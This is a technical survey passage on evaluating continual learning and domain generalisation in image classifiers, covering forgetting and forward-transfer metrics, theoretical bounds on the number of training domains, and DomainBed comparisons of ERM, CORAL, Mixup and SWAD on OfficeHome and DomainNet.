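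Accuracy is also a coarse way to detect forgetting, because it changes only when the model's top answer changes from right to wrong or back. Suppose a model's probability for "alarm clock" on a picture of an alarm clock falls from 0.9 to 0.4, and no other class has more than 0.3. The model is much less certain, but its answer is still correct, so the accuracy matrix stays the same. *The Gentle Collapse* (2026) proposes six metrics that can detect such changes, including the probability the model gives to the correct class and that class's rank among the model's predictions.

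Forgetting is harder to interpret when the set of classes grows. The survey *Class-incremental learning* points out that accuracy on old classes falls partly because the model has more classes to choose from, so some of the measured forgetting reflects a harder task rather than lost knowledge. It therefore uses average accuracy as its main metric. *New metrics for analyzing continual learners* (2023) raises a similar objection and proposes measures that account for the growing difficulty. In domain-incremental learning on OfficeHome, the model chooses among the same 65 classes at every stage, so this problem doesn't arise.

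### Forward transfer has several definitions

*Forward transfer* is the effect of earlier training on tasks that come later. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato measure it with the cells immediately above the diagonal, each of which gives the accuracy on a domain just before the model trains on it:

(1/(T − 1)) Σ [R(j − 1, j) − b(j)], summed over j = 2, …, T

Here b(j) is the accuracy of a randomly initialised network on domain *j*. The three cells in the example are 45, 64 and 74, and their mean is 61.0. A random guess among 65 classes is right about 1.5% of the time, and subtracting this from the mean gives a forward transfer of about 59.5 points.

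Subtracting b(j), the randomly initialised baseline, removes very little when the network is pretrained. Much of the 45% on Clipart after training on Art could come from features learned in pretraining, and this baseline does not separate them from what the network learned from Art. The problem is most obvious with CLIP, whose accuracy before any training on OfficeHome would be a more informative baseline.

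Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues dropped b(j), so that the measure could not be negative, and averaged all the cells above the diagonal instead of only those next to it. In the example, this is

(45 + 65 + 70 + 64 + 68 + 74) / 6 = 64.3

This definition is still in use. *FreeMOCA* (2026), a paper on classifying malicious software, gives the same formula.

*Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past* (2020) instead uses the diagonal, which holds the accuracy on each task immediately after learning it, and subtracts the accuracy of a separate model trained on that task alone. If such models scored 74% on Clipart, 90% on Product and 84% on Real-World, the differences would be −2, −2 and +2, which average to a forward transfer of −0.7. This version measures whether earlier stages help the model learn a new domain, whereas the other two measure how well it does on that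 domain without having trained on it.

The same invented run has a forward transfer of 59.5, 64.3 or −0.7, depending on the definition, so a forward transfer figure is hard to interpret without its formula.

A single score that combines the metrics depends on how they are weighted. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues combined seven measures, including memory use and computation, in an experiment on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. With equal weights, plain sequential training scored 0.514 and retraining from scratch on all the data so far scored 0.513, although their accuracies were 0.38 and 0.72. With more weight on accuracy, retraining scored clearly higher. The researchers treat the combined score as optional.

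### Retention below the diagonal, generalisation above it

Final average accuracy, average incremental accuracy and forgetting all leave out the cells above the diagonal. If all six of those cells in the example fell to 20%, the model would be far worse at recognising objects in a new style, but its headline score would still be 75.25%. A high final average shows that the model learned each domain and retained most of it, but not that it can classify images from domains it has not trained on.

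The mean of the cells above the diagonal, 64.3%, measures accuracy on domains that the model has not yet trained on. It is eleven points below the final average, but the two averages also cover different mixes of domains. A domain appears above the diagonal once for each stage before its own, so Real-World accounts for three of the six cells, Product two, Clipart one and Art none. Averaging within each domain first, and then over the three domains, gives 60.1%. If the training order were reversed, Art would account for three cells and Real-World none, so the order would affect the score even if it had no effect on learning.

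The cells also differ in how many source domains the model has learned, with one in the first row, two in the second and three in the third. The mean accuracies above the diagonal in these rows are 60%, 66% and 74%, but this rise doesn't prove that extra sources help, because the later rows cover fewer and easier domains. It is fairer to compare accuracies within one column. Accuracy on Real-World goes from 70% to 68% to 74% as the model learns Art, then Clipart, then Product.

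The last of these figures, R(3, 4) = 74%, closely resembles a leave-one-domain-out result, because the model has trained on Art, Clipart and Product, and Real-World is the unseen domain. But here the model learned the source domains one at a time and had already lost some accuracy on the first two (Art was down to 66% and Clipart to 62%). A lower score than in the standard test could therefore reflect forgetting, even if the method generalises well when trained on all the source domains together.

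It is also only one such test. The full leave-one-domain-out score holds out every domain in turn, so to match it researchers would have to train four sequences, each ending with a different domain, and average the four cells. Each sequence could take its three source domains in several orders. Choosing settings by final average accuracy would also be oracle selection, because that average includes the last domain.

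Lin, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *The CLEAR Benchmark*, argue for routinely looking at scores above the diagonal. Their dataset sorts photographs from 2004 to 2014 by upload date into ten periods, each with the same eleven classes. They test a model on the period that follows its training data, since people use a model on data from after its training. They found that the common practice of testing on held-out images from the training periods overstates performance.

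In the OfficeHome example, the corresponding means are 80.25% for the diagonal and 61.0% for the cells just above it. The comparison with CLEAR is imperfect, because CLEAR's photographs change gradually from one period to the next, whereas OfficeHome domains such as art and clip art have no natural order.

### Domain Generalizable Continual Learning

A task sequence can also change the classes and the domain together. *Domain Generalizable Continual Learning* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduced a setting in which each task adds new classes, shown in only one domain. The model must then recognise those classes in every domain it has encountered in any task.

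The researchers divide OfficeHome's 65 classes into five tasks of 13, and DomainNet's classes into ten tasks of about 35. They assign each task a domain at random, using every domain at least once. A model might learn alarm clocks and twelve other classes from clip art, then the next thirteen classes from photographs. At the end, it has to recognise alarm clocks in photographs too, although it has seen them only as clip art.

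In this setting, the model trains on five of the 20 combinations of task and domain in OfficeHome, and on 10 of the 60 in DomainNet. In the ordinary class-incremental tests that Yan and colleagues use for comparison, each task includes images from every domain.

Let a(t, d) be the accuracy on the classes of task *t* in domain *d*, let dₜ be the domain in which the model learned that task, and let S be the set of all domains used in training. Each metric computes one number per task and averages it over the tasks. The last column gives this number for an invented OfficeHome task. The model learned the task from Product images, and its accuracy is 90% on Product, 75% on Art, 60% on Clipart and 85% on Real-World.

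| Metric | Value for task *t* | Example (%) |
|---|---|---|
| In-domain accuracy | a(t, dₜ) | 90 |
| Out-domain accuracy | mean of a(t, d) over the domains in S except dₜ | 73.3 |
| Worst-case accuracy | lowest a(t, d) over the domains in S except dₜ | 60 |
| All-domain accuracy | mean of a(t, d) over all domains in S | 77.5 |
| Unseen-domain accuracy | a(t, d) for a domain *d* outside S | not available |

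In-domain accuracy measures learning and retention under familiar conditions, while out-domain accuracy measures how well the model recognises a class in a style it has seen only in other classes. The two can differ widely. In experiments by Yan and colleagues on a dataset of digits, one method scored 89.25% in-domain and 1.44% out-domain.

The second figure is well below the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits. This may be because the style of an image reveals its task during training. If a model has seen photographs only in the task with chairs and lamps, it can learn that a photograph probably shows a chair or a lamp, and it will then misclassify photographs of alarm clocks. This shortcut lowers out-domain accuracy but can raise in-domain accuracy.

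Worst-case accuracy is the average of each task's lowest accuracy on any domain. The worst domain can therefore differ between tasks, whereas the worst-domain score in leave-one-domain-out testing comes from a single domain.

Yan and colleagues treat all-domain accuracy as their main metric. Their formulas give in-domain accuracy a weight of a quarter on OfficeHome and a sixth on DomainNet, and out-domain accuracy the rest. All-domain accuracy should therefore lie between the other two, but some published results fall outside that range. On DomainNet, the method HiDe-PreT has an all-domain accuracy of 31.80%, above both its in-domain accuracy of 24.47% and its out-domain accuracy of 26.46%. The researchers may have weighted all-domain accuracy by the number of images, but this weighting is not in their formulas.

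Their version of forgetting also differs from the standard one. It includes the last stage when finding the best accuracy, so it can never be negative, and it divides by the number of tasks T instead of T − 1. These rules would give a forgetting of 5.0 points instead of 6.7 for the four domains in the earlier matrix.

Yan and colleagues usually call a domain unseen if the model has not trained on it for the task in question, even if it has trained on that domain for other tasks. Only their unseen-domain accuracy uses a domain missing from the whole sequence, as in domain generalisation. They report it for two other datasets, one of objects filmed under varying conditions and one of digits, but not for OfficeHome or DomainNet, where the tasks use all the domains. They could have held one back, as they did for the digits, where they spread five tasks over three domains and kept the fourth for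 testing. The same design would work on OfficeHome, which also has four domains and five tasks.

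## Theory: what four or six domains can establish

A leave-one-domain-out score averages accuracy over four domains on OfficeHome and six on DomainNet, but most users want to know how a model will do on styles in neither dataset. To estimate that from the score, they have to assume something about how the tested domains relate to those other styles. Learning theorists have worked out what follows from several such assumptions.

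### Domains as random draws

The standard assumption comes from Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2011), in *Generalizing from Several Related Classification Tasks to a New Unlabeled Sample*. They treat each domain as a random draw from a distribution over domains, μ. Data then come from two rounds of sampling, first a domain P from μ and then labelled images from P. The quantity to minimise is the expected error on a new domain:

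E(f) = mean over P ~ μ of [ mean over (x, y) ~ P of ℓ(f(x), y) ]

If OfficeHome's four domains were independent draws from μ, each test would measure a model's accuracy on one random domain after training on three others. The benchmark mean would then be an unbiased estimate of a training method's expected accuracy on a new domain after training on three others.

Blanchard and colleagues studied blood samples, treating each patient as a domain. The task is to pick out one type of white blood cell from the measurements of thousands of cells. They trained on ten patients and tested on 25 others. Pooling the ten patients' data gave an error of 2.32%, and their own method, which also uses the new patient's unlabelled cells, gave 2.29%. Here μ has a fairly clear meaning, because a laboratory's future patients come from much the same population as its past ones. For pictures, μ is much harder to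 define, because someone would have to decide whether it includes woodcuts and X-rays and how often doodles come up. Without those decisions, the benchmark mean estimates an average over an undefined population.

Even if μ is well defined, a handful of domains gives little information about it. Blanchard and colleagues prove an error bound in which one term shrinks as the number of examples per domain grows, but the others shrink only with the number of domains N, at the rate 1/√N, so halving them takes four times as many domains. Albuquerque, Monteiro and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing to unseen domains via distribution matching*, conclude that estimating the expected error is uninformative with a practical number of source domains.

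### A bound that needs the test domain

A second line of theory drops μ and compares the source domain S directly with one test domain T. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove that for every classifier *h* in a given class,

error on T ≤ error on S + ½ div(S, T) + λ

plus a small term for estimating the divergence from a finite sample. The divergence div(S, T) depends on how often two classifiers in the class disagree with each other. It is twice the largest difference, over all pairs, between their rate of disagreement on S and on T. The last term, λ, is the lowest total error on S and T that any single classifier in the class can reach.

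To prove the bound, let *h\** be the classifier that reaches λ. The error of *h* on T is at most the error of *h\** on T plus the rate at which *h* and *h\** disagree on T. That rate is at most ½ div(S, T) higher than their disagreement rate on S, and their disagreement rate on S is at most the sum of their errors on S. Combining these inequalities gives the result.

With several source domains, S can be a weighted mixture of them, and the bound is tighter if some mixture resembles the test domain. But every version of the bound needs images from the test domain, unlabelled ones to estimate the divergence and labelled ones to compute λ. In domain generalisation researchers have neither, so the bound can't certify accuracy on a style that nobody has sampled. It can explain after the fact why a transfer worked, or support an argument that a new style is close to a known one.

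The bound is also likely to be loose on these benchmarks. A flexible network can easily tell doodles from photographs, which pushes ½ div(S, T) towards its maximum of 1. A bound of 1 or more is consistent with any error rate, low or high.

The other terms are still needed even if the link between image and label is assumed to stay the same. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example with points evenly spaced along a line. The odd-numbered points form the source domain and all have label 0, while the even-numbered points form the test domain and all have label 1. No point changes its label between domains. For classifiers that cut the line at a single threshold, the divergence is close to zero, and each domain is trivial to classify by itself. Yet the best threshold for the source domain gets almost every test point wrong, because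 λ is large. The paper proves that, without labelled test data, no algorithm can guarantee success if the only assumptions are a stable labelling rule and either a small divergence or a small λ.

### How many domains a small error takes

Wang, Wu and Zhang (2024), in *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains*, return to the random-draw model and prove a lower bound. They let the learner see unlimited data from each of N source domains, and ask how far its error must still exceed that of the best possible classifier on the hardest problem of a certain kind. The excess is at least

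c · min( (K − 1)/(Nh), √((K − 1)/N) )

where c is a constant, K is the number of distinct inputs in the problem, and h, between 0 and 1, measures how consistently an input keeps its label from one domain to the next. To guarantee an excess error of ε, a method therefore needs a number of domains that grows at least like 1/ε when labels are fairly consistent, and like 1/ε² when they are close to random. Halving the error takes two to four times as many domains, however many images each one has.

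Wang and colleagues point to the four domains of OfficeHome and the six of DomainNet as examples of benchmarks with too few. The theorem fits these datasets only loosely, though. In the hard problems behind the proof, the same input can have different labels in different domains, whereas a drawing of an alarm clock is an alarm clock in any domain. The theorem also assumes that N is at least the VC dimension of the class of classifiers, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For a deep network this is vastly more than six. (Having fewer domains can't make the problem easier, since a learner could always ignore some, so the error for small N is at least the bound's value when N equals the VC dimension.)

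Their experiments use coloured handwritten digits, where the domains differ in how strongly colour predicts the label. ERM's accuracy on a new domain rose from 67.0% with four source domains to 72.3% with ten and 74.4% with 192. Accuracy can reach only about 75%, because a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong. Each domain had 7,000 images, so models with more domains also had more images, although the digits must have repeated. The researchers left out OfficeHome because they could not generate more domains for it.

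A good average can also hide complete failure on some domains. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, note that a classifier with an average error of 0.25 could be always right on three-quarters of domains and always wrong on the rest. They therefore aim for an error below some threshold τ on almost every domain. They assume only that some classifier in the class has an error below τ by a margin α on every domain.

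The number of domains needed then depends on a quantity called the domain shattering dimension, *d*. It is the size of the largest set of domains for which, whichever subset is chosen, some classifier in the class has an error below τ − α on every domain in the subset and above τ on every other domain in the set. After training on N random domains, the share of domains with an error above τ is at most about d/N, up to logarithmic factors, and a nearly matching lower bound shows that this can't be improved much in general. If all domains are similar enough, *d* is 1 and a few dozen training domains may be plenty. In the worst case, *d* is slightly larger than the VC dimension. Four domains can't establish which case applies to visual styles, since they could show at most that *d* is at least four.

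A simpler calculation avoids *d*. Suppose a fixed classifier succeeds on four new domains drawn at random. If it fails on a share γ of all domains, the chance of four successes is (1 − γ)⁴, which drops below 5% only when γ is above 53%. Four successes out of four are therefore compatible with failure on half of all domains. With six successes the limit is 39%, and lowering it to 10% would take 29 domains without a failure.

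### Regularised ERM

If the number of domains is the bottleneck, a cleverer training method might still make better use of them. Gouk, Bohdal and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods*, argue that there is little to gain in general. They assume that domains are random draws and that the link between image and label is stable. With N source domains and *m* images in each, ERM's expected error exceeds that of the best classifier in the class by at most

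2 × (complexity over images) + 2 × (complexity over domains)

Complexity here is *Rademacher complexity*, which measures how well the class can fit random noise. For typical classes, the first term shrinks like 1/√(mN) and the second like 1/√N. With Art as the unseen domain of OfficeHome, there are about 10,500 training images but only three source domains, so these rates are about 0.01 and 0.58, and the second term dominates. If a network is flexible enough to be right on any subset of the three source domains and wrong on the others, the second term is about 1 and the bound guarantees nothing.

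Gouk and colleagues also prove a lower bound for the best possible algorithm on the hardest problem. It shrinks at the same rates, so no general-purpose method can improve on ERM's rates in the worst case. A method could still beat ERM on OfficeHome, which may be far from the worst case, or by exploiting extra knowledge about visual styles. The researchers acknowledge that the hardest problem may be uninteresting, so they repeat the analysis for two narrower settings and reach similar conclusions about ERM.

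In one of these settings, any image that can occur in one domain can also occur in every other, and its probability differs between domains by at most a fixed factor. The 1/√N term then disappears, and plenty of data from a single domain is enough, provided the class contains the true labelling rule. Hospitals with different mixes of the same kinds of patient might come close to this setting. DomainNet doesn't fit it, because its photographs would practically never appear among its doodles.

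When nothing is known beyond the stable labelling rule, Gouk and colleagues advise heavy *regularisation*, which means penalising complex models during training. They reason that a model can overfit to its source domains as well as to its training images, so the best model for a new domain is simpler than the best for new images from familiar domains. An earlier version of the paper, *Finding lost DG* by Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), tested this with linear classifiers on features from a fixed pretrained network. On all six datasets, including OfficeHome, the best setting for unseen domains used stronger regularisation than the best setting for familiar ones.

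Li and colleagues recommend choosing the strength by leave-one-domain-out cross-validation within the source domains. On TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife photographs, this method gave 45.4% accuracy, against 38.8% with validation on held-out images from the source domains. On OfficeHome it made little difference, with 73.6% against 73.1% for one pretrained network and 72.2% against 72.3% for another.

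### Uncertainty across domains and across seeds

The random-draw model also gives error bars for a benchmark mean. In the 2020 results of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, ERM's four OfficeHome accuracies (62.7, 53.4, 76.5 and 77.3) have a standard deviation of about 11.5 points. If the domains were a random sample, the standard error of the mean would be 11.5/√4, or about 5.8 points. That is more than ten times the reported 0.5, which reflects only the variation between reruns on the same domains.

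| ERM accuracy (%) | OfficeHome | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over domains | 67.5 | 41.2 |
| Standard deviation across domains | 11.5 | 20.3 |
| Standard error, if domains were a random sample | 5.8 | 8.3 |
| 95% interval for the mean over all domains | 49 to 86 | 20 to 62 |
| Reported standard error over repetitions | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The intervals are wide partly because a standard deviation computed from four or six values is very uncertain. The usual correction widens the OfficeHome interval from two standard errors on each side to 3.2.

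Accuracy on a single new domain is even harder to predict than the mean. Li and colleagues use an inequality, valid for any distribution, under which the error on a random new domain is at most two standard deviations above the mean error with a probability of at least 80%. Even if the mean accuracy of 67.5% and the standard deviation of 11.5 points were exactly right for the whole population of domains, the inequality would guarantee only 44% accuracy at that level of confidence.

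### Comparing methods on the same domains

Researchers mostly use these benchmarks to compare methods, and for that purpose the figure of 5.8 points overstates the uncertainty. Every method is less accurate on Clipart than on Real-World, so comparing two methods domain by domain cancels out much of the variation.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz list an earlier published result for OfficeHome of 59.2, 52.3, 74.6 and 76.0. ERM's advantage over it is 3.5, 1.1, 1.9 and 1.3 points, an average of 1.95. The standard deviation of these differences is only 1.1, which gives a standard error of about 0.5 and a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 3.7 points. (The two results come from different experimental set-ups, so the gap can't be credited to ERM itself, but the arithmetic is the same for a fair comparison.)

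Four domains are very few, even for paired comparisons. If two methods were equally good and each domain were a coin toss, one of them would win on all four OfficeHome domains one time in eight, and on all six DomainNet domains one time in 32. A test that counts only wins and losses therefore can't reach the usual 5% significance level on OfficeHome.

The paired standard error also treats the domains as independent, but in leave-one-domain-out testing they are not. Any two OfficeHome models share two of their three source domains, and any two DomainNet models share four of five. Each domain is also the test domain once and a source domain every other time. If a method learns especially well from Real-World photographs, its accuracy can rise on all three other domains, and these apparently separate gains have a single cause. The true uncertainty may then be larger than the formula gives.

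Pairing also doesn't correct for the fact that the domains in both datasets were hand-picked rather than drawn at random from a larger population. The intervals above therefore show what a random sample of this size could establish and are not real margins of error for new styles. A researcher who expects a two-point gain to carry over to woodcuts has to argue that woodcuts resemble the tested styles in the ways that affect how well the method works.

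## Controlled comparisons of training methods

Theory gives no general reason to expect a method to beat ERM, but a method could still suit the particular styles in OfficeHome and DomainNet. Only experiments can show whether one does. Experiments published before 2020 were hard to compare, because researchers used different networks, tuned them differently and sometimes did not state how they had chosen their hyperparameters.

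### The DomainBed experiments

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used DomainBed to compare methods under equal conditions. On OfficeHome and DomainNet, every method used the same pretrained ResNet-50, with 20 hyperparameter draws per test domain and three repetitions. The first version, from 2020, compared nine methods on seven datasets and required training 45,900 networks. The 2021 conference version raised these totals to fourteen methods and 58,000 networks.

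Four of the methods give an idea of the range:

- CORAL adds a penalty when the means and covariances of the network's features differ between source domains.
- Mixup trains on blends of two images *x* and *x′* from different domains, λx + (1 − λ)x′, and blends their labels in the same proportion.
- Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) gives more weight to source domains with larger errors.
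- IRM (invariant risk minimisation) looks for features that let one and the same last layer be the best one for every source domain.

The table shows percentage accuracies under training-domain validation, which selects models using held-out images from the source domains. The last two columns are means over all seven datasets.

| Method | OfficeHome, 2020 | OfficeHome, 2021 | DomainNet, 2020 | DomainNet, 2021 | All seven, 2020 | All seven, 2021 |
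|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.5 ± 0.5 | 66.5 ± 0.3 | 41.2 ± 0.2 | 40.9 ± 0.1 | 67.0 | 66.6 |
| CORAL | 68.6 ± 0.4 | 68.7 ± 0.3 | 41.8 ± 0.2 | 41.5 ± 0.1 | 67.2 | 67.5 |
| Mixup | 69.0 ± 0.1 | 68.1 ± 0.3 | 39.6 ± 0.1 | 39.2 ± 0.1 | 67.1 | 66.7 |
| Group DRO | 66.9 ± 0.3 | 66.0 ± 0.7 | 33.7 ± 0.2 | 33.3 ± 0.2 | 65.5 | 64.8 |
| IRM | 66.6 ± 1.0 | 64.3 ± 2.2 | 35.7 ± 1.9 | 33.9 ± 2.8 | 66.0 | 65.4 |

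The best-known finding is that no method beat ERM's seven-dataset average by more than one point, whichever selection rule the researchers used. This is true of the 2020 results, where the largest lead is 0.9 points. The 2021 paper repeats the claim, but in its results with leave-one-domain-out cross-validation, CORAL averages 65.0% and ERM 63.2%. About 40% of that 1.8-point lead comes from TerraIncognita, the wildlife dataset, where both scores vary a lot between repetitions.

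Differences are larger on single datasets. On OfficeHome, CORAL leads ERM by 1.1 points in the 2020 version and 2.2 in the 2021 version, and Mixup leads by 1.5 and 1.6. In 2021 Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reported that no improvement over ERM was statistically significant. CORAL's 2.2-point lead is about five times the standard error of the difference, which would be significant for a single planned comparison, but 13 methods were compared with ERM on seven datasets. The stronger evidence is that both methods lead ERM on OfficeHome in both versions and under all three selection rules.

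That makes a small benefit on these four domains likely, but it is weak evidence of a benefit on a fifth. CORAL's lead in 2021 was 4.0 points on Art, 2.0 on Clipart, 0.7 on Product and 1.8 on Real-World. If the four domains are treated as a random sample, the 95% interval for the average lead runs from about −0.1 to 4.3 points. Mixup's benefit does not carry over to DomainNet, where Mixup trails ERM by 1.6 points in one version and 1.7 in the other.

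Group DRO loses more than seven points on DomainNet, which may be because of how it weights the source domains. After each training step, it multiplies the weight of each source domain *d* by exp(η ℓ_d), where ℓ_d is the current loss on that domain, and rescales the weights so that they add up to one. With the default η of 0.01, if a domain's loss stays one unit above the others', its weight grows by a factor of about 2.7 relative to theirs every 100 steps. Over 5,000 steps, almost all the weight could move to a domain that stays hard, such as infograph. Even with the lowest η in the search range, 0.001, the same gap in loss would increase that domain's relative weight by a factor of about 150 over those 5,000 steps.

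The 2021 results fit this explanation. When infograph is the test domain, and so can't dominate training, group DRO's accuracy is 7% lower than ERM's in relative terms, compared with 13% to 28% lower for the other test domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz think most methods come close to ERM's accuracy because the hyperparameter search includes settings that nearly turn them into ERM, such as a penalty close to zero, but group DRO may have had no such setting on DomainNet.

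Another low score probably came from the search range. MMD, which also penalises differences between the features of different domains, scored 39.4% on DomainNet in 2020 but 23.4 ± 9.5% in 2021. A standard error this large suggests that training failed in at least one repetition. Yu and colleagues found that the training loss did not fall with DomainBed's range for the penalty strength. When they lowered the range tenfold, MMD scored 39.3%, the same as ERM in their experiment. Their networks were pretrained differently, so this score can't be compared with DomainBed's. MMD's 17.5-point deficit to ERM in the 2021 table is therefore weak evidence against the method.

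The DomainBed papers also compare ERM with scores that other researchers had published. In the 2021 version, ERM averages 81.9% over four datasets, while the best earlier results on those datasets average 81.6%. ERM scored lower on one of the four, PACS, a small dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. It reached 85.5% there, against a published 87.8% for a method called RSC, but RSC scored only 85.2% when retrained in DomainBed. Retraining raised the OfficeHome score of SagNet, which randomises image style during training, from a published 62.3% to 68.1%, probably in large part because some earlier work used the smaller ResNet-18. That 5.8-point rise is bigger than any method's lead over ERM on OfficeHome in either version.

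### How much the selection rule matters

On these two datasets, changing the selection rule moves ERM's accuracy by less than a point:

| ERM accuracy (%) | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation | Oracle selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeHome, 2020 | 67.5 | 67.3 | 67.1 |
| OfficeHome, 2021 | 66.5 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| DomainNet, 2020 | 41.2 | 40.8 | 41.6 |
| DomainNet, 2021 | 40.9 | 40.6 | 41.3 |

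The model-selection rule matters more on some datasets other than OfficeHome and DomainNet. Across all seven datasets in the 2021 results, ERM averaged 66.6% with training-domain validation, 63.2% with leave-one-domain-out validation and 68.7% with oracle selection. About 90% of oracle selection's advantage over training-domain validation came from TerraIncognita and Colored MNIST. Colored MNIST is a set of handwritten digits whose colour helps predict the label. In one domain the link between colour and label is reversed, so validation on the other domains favours models that will fail there. ERM scored 10.0% on that domain with training-domain validation and 28.7% with oracle selection. OfficeHome and DomainNet have no deliberately reversed cue, and models that do well on their source styles seem to do about as well as any on the unseen one.

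Selecting models by their accuracy on the test domain (oracle selection) can give a larger advantage when the hyperparameter search is larger. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated the ERM experiment on PACS with 100 hyperparameter draws instead of 20. Accuracy with oracle selection rose from 86.7% to 88.0%, while accuracy with training-domain validation fell from 85.5% to 85.2%, so the gap grew from 1.2 to 2.8 points. Accuracy with leave-one-domain-out cross-validation rose from 83.0% to 84.4% but was still the lowest of the three.

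Yu and colleagues' oracle-selection experiment on DomainNet gives an idea of how much such peeking can raise accuracy. To peek, they chose the settings with the highest test accuracy, either separately for each of the three test domains or once for all three. The table shows their results for each domain.

| Test domain | Source validation (%) | Peeking, separate choices (%) | Peeking, one shared choice (%) |
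|---|---|---|---|
| Quickdraw | 11.09 | 11.42 | 10.81 |
| Real | 60.75 | 62.57 | 62.54 |
| Sketch | 47.98 | 48.30 | 48.07 |
| Mean | 39.94 | 40.76 | 40.47 |

The gain falls from 0.82 points to 0.57 when one choice has to serve two domains, and to 0.53 when it has to serve all three. Nearly all of the remaining gain is on photographs, and the shared choice is worse for doodles than no peeking. These figures have no error bars.

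A gain of 0.82 points is small compared with the gap between ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, but it is larger than CORAL's 0.6-point lead over ERM on DomainNet. A little tuning on the test domain could therefore create or hide a lead of that size. The effect was also larger on NICO++, a set of photographs sorted by background and conditions, where a shared choice cut the gain from 1.26 to 0.72 points for one group of domains and from 0.49 to 0.10 for the other.

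### Weight averaging

A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Ordinary training keeps the weights from a single checkpoint, whereas *weight averaging* combines the weights from many points in the same run. *SelfReg* (2021) sets out the basic procedure, which works as follows:

1. Train the network as usual until step *m*, when it is already fairly accurate.
2. Keep training, and save a copy of the weights every *c* steps.
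3. Average the copies, one weight at a time.
4. Use the averages as the weights of the final network.

With k + 1 copies, the final weights are

w_avg = (1/(k + 1)) Σ w(m + ic), summed over i = 0, …, k

where w(t) stands for the weights after step *t*. The result is a single network, so classifying an image takes no more computation than before.

A simple calculation shows why averaging weights might help. Suppose that late in training one weight fluctuates around its best value w\* with variance σ², and that the loss near w\* is ½h(w − w\*)² plus a constant. A single copy has an average excess loss of ½hσ². The average of *n* independent copies has variance σ²/n, so its average excess loss is only ½hσ²/n. Copies from the same run are correlated, so the real reduction is smaller.

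*SWAD* (2021) offers a further reason, based on *flat minima*, which are regions where the loss stays low when the weights change a little. The same weights give a somewhat different loss on an unseen domain, and the loss should rise less for a solution in the middle of a wide, flat region than for one in a narrow one. Stochastic weight averaging keeps the learning rate high or raises it periodically, so that the weights move between several good solutions, and averages copies saved every few passes through the data. SWAD (Stochastic Weight Averaging Densely) saves a copy at every step, and uses the validation loss on the source domains to decide when to start and stop.

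*SelfReg* states that flatter minima guarantee better generalisation, which is too strong. A model in a region of the loss surface that is flat for photographs and clip art could still perform poorly on doodles.

Averaging also makes model selection less of a gamble. *Ensemble of Averages* (2021) tracked accuracy during training on PACS and TerraIncognita. Without averaging, accuracy on the unseen domain was unstable, which made validation accuracy on the source domains an unreliable guide to the best checkpoint. Averaging reduced the instability. The proposed method keeps a running average of the weights in each of several training runs, and then combines the predictions of the averaged networks. A running average needs no stored copies, since the *n*th set of weights updates it directly:

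new average = old average + (wₙ − old average)/n

With a ResNet-50, this method averages 72.5% on OfficeHome (69.1% on Art, 59.8% on Clipart, 79.5% on Product and 81.5% on Real-World), six points above ERM in the 2021 DomainBed results. But it combines several networks, which usually raises accuracy by itself and multiplies the computation needed to classify an image. A fairer baseline would combine the same number of ordinary ERM networks.

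SWAD produces a single network, so it is easier to compare with ERM. In a table compiled by Yu and colleagues, it scores 70.6 ± 0.2% on OfficeHome and 46.5 ± 0.1% on DomainNet, against 66.5% and 40.9% for ERM. These gains of 4.1 and 5.6 points are far larger than the variation between repeated runs. However, the scores come from separate papers. SWAD also trained for 15,000 steps on DomainNet, three times the DomainBed default, so some of the 5.6-point gain could come from longer training.

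Yu and colleagues then reran ten methods with equal training lengths and ten hyperparameter draws for each. They trained the best settings twice more with new seeds but did not repeat the search, so their error bars, unlike DomainBed's, leave out variation from the search. They used a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16 transformer, both pretrained differently from DomainBed's networks. For DomainNet, they also held out two domains at a time. These changes affect the scores but are the same for every method. The table gives each method's lead over ERM in percentage points.

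| Method | OfficeHome: DomainBed 2021 | OfficeHome: ResNet-50 rerun | OfficeHome: ViT rerun | DomainNet: DomainBed 2021 | DomainNet: ResNet-50 rerun | DomainNet: ViT rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAD | not tested | +5.3 | +3.4 | not tested | +3.6 | +2.2 |
| CORAL | +2.2 | +5.3 | −0.2 | +0.6 | +1.9 | +0.1 |
| Mixup | +1.6 | +3.2 | +2.0 | −1.7 | −0.1 | +0.6 |
| Group DRO | −0.5 | +0.1 | 0.0 | −7.6 | −3.0 | −2.5 |
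| IRM | −2.2 | +0.6 | +0.2 | −7.0 | −0.2 | −0.1 |

SWAD clearly leads in all four reruns and had the highest average on every leaderboard Yu and colleagues compiled, including those for networks without pretraining. These results are much better evidence than the original comparison because the baseline had the same tuning and training time. CORAL matches SWAD on OfficeHome with the ResNet-50 but has no advantage with the transformer. Mixup helps on OfficeHome every time but does little or nothing on DomainNet. IRM's seven-point deficit on DomainNet almost disappears, so it may have come from unstable training in DomainBed, where its standard error was 2.8 points.

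CORAL, group DRO and IRM all use domain labels to look for something stable across the source domains, but the most dependable gain came from weight averaging, which does not use them. This fits the theoretical argument that a general-purpose method has little to gain from a handful of domains, and that simpler or more stable solutions may help instead.

Almost any training method can add weight averaging, so comparisons have to treat it consistently. *SelfReg* uses it in a separate experiment but leaves it out of the DomainBed comparison for fairness. A comparison that included it would need to average the baseline's weights too.

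### ResNet-50 results from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers report ResNet-50 scores three to five points above DomainBed's ERM. How much of this gain comes from the new methods depends heavily on the baseline, because published ERM scores for the same pretrained network also differ. On OfficeHome they include 63.6%, 65.5%, 66.5%, 66.6%, 67.5% and 67.6%. *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* reports both the lowest and the highest of these.

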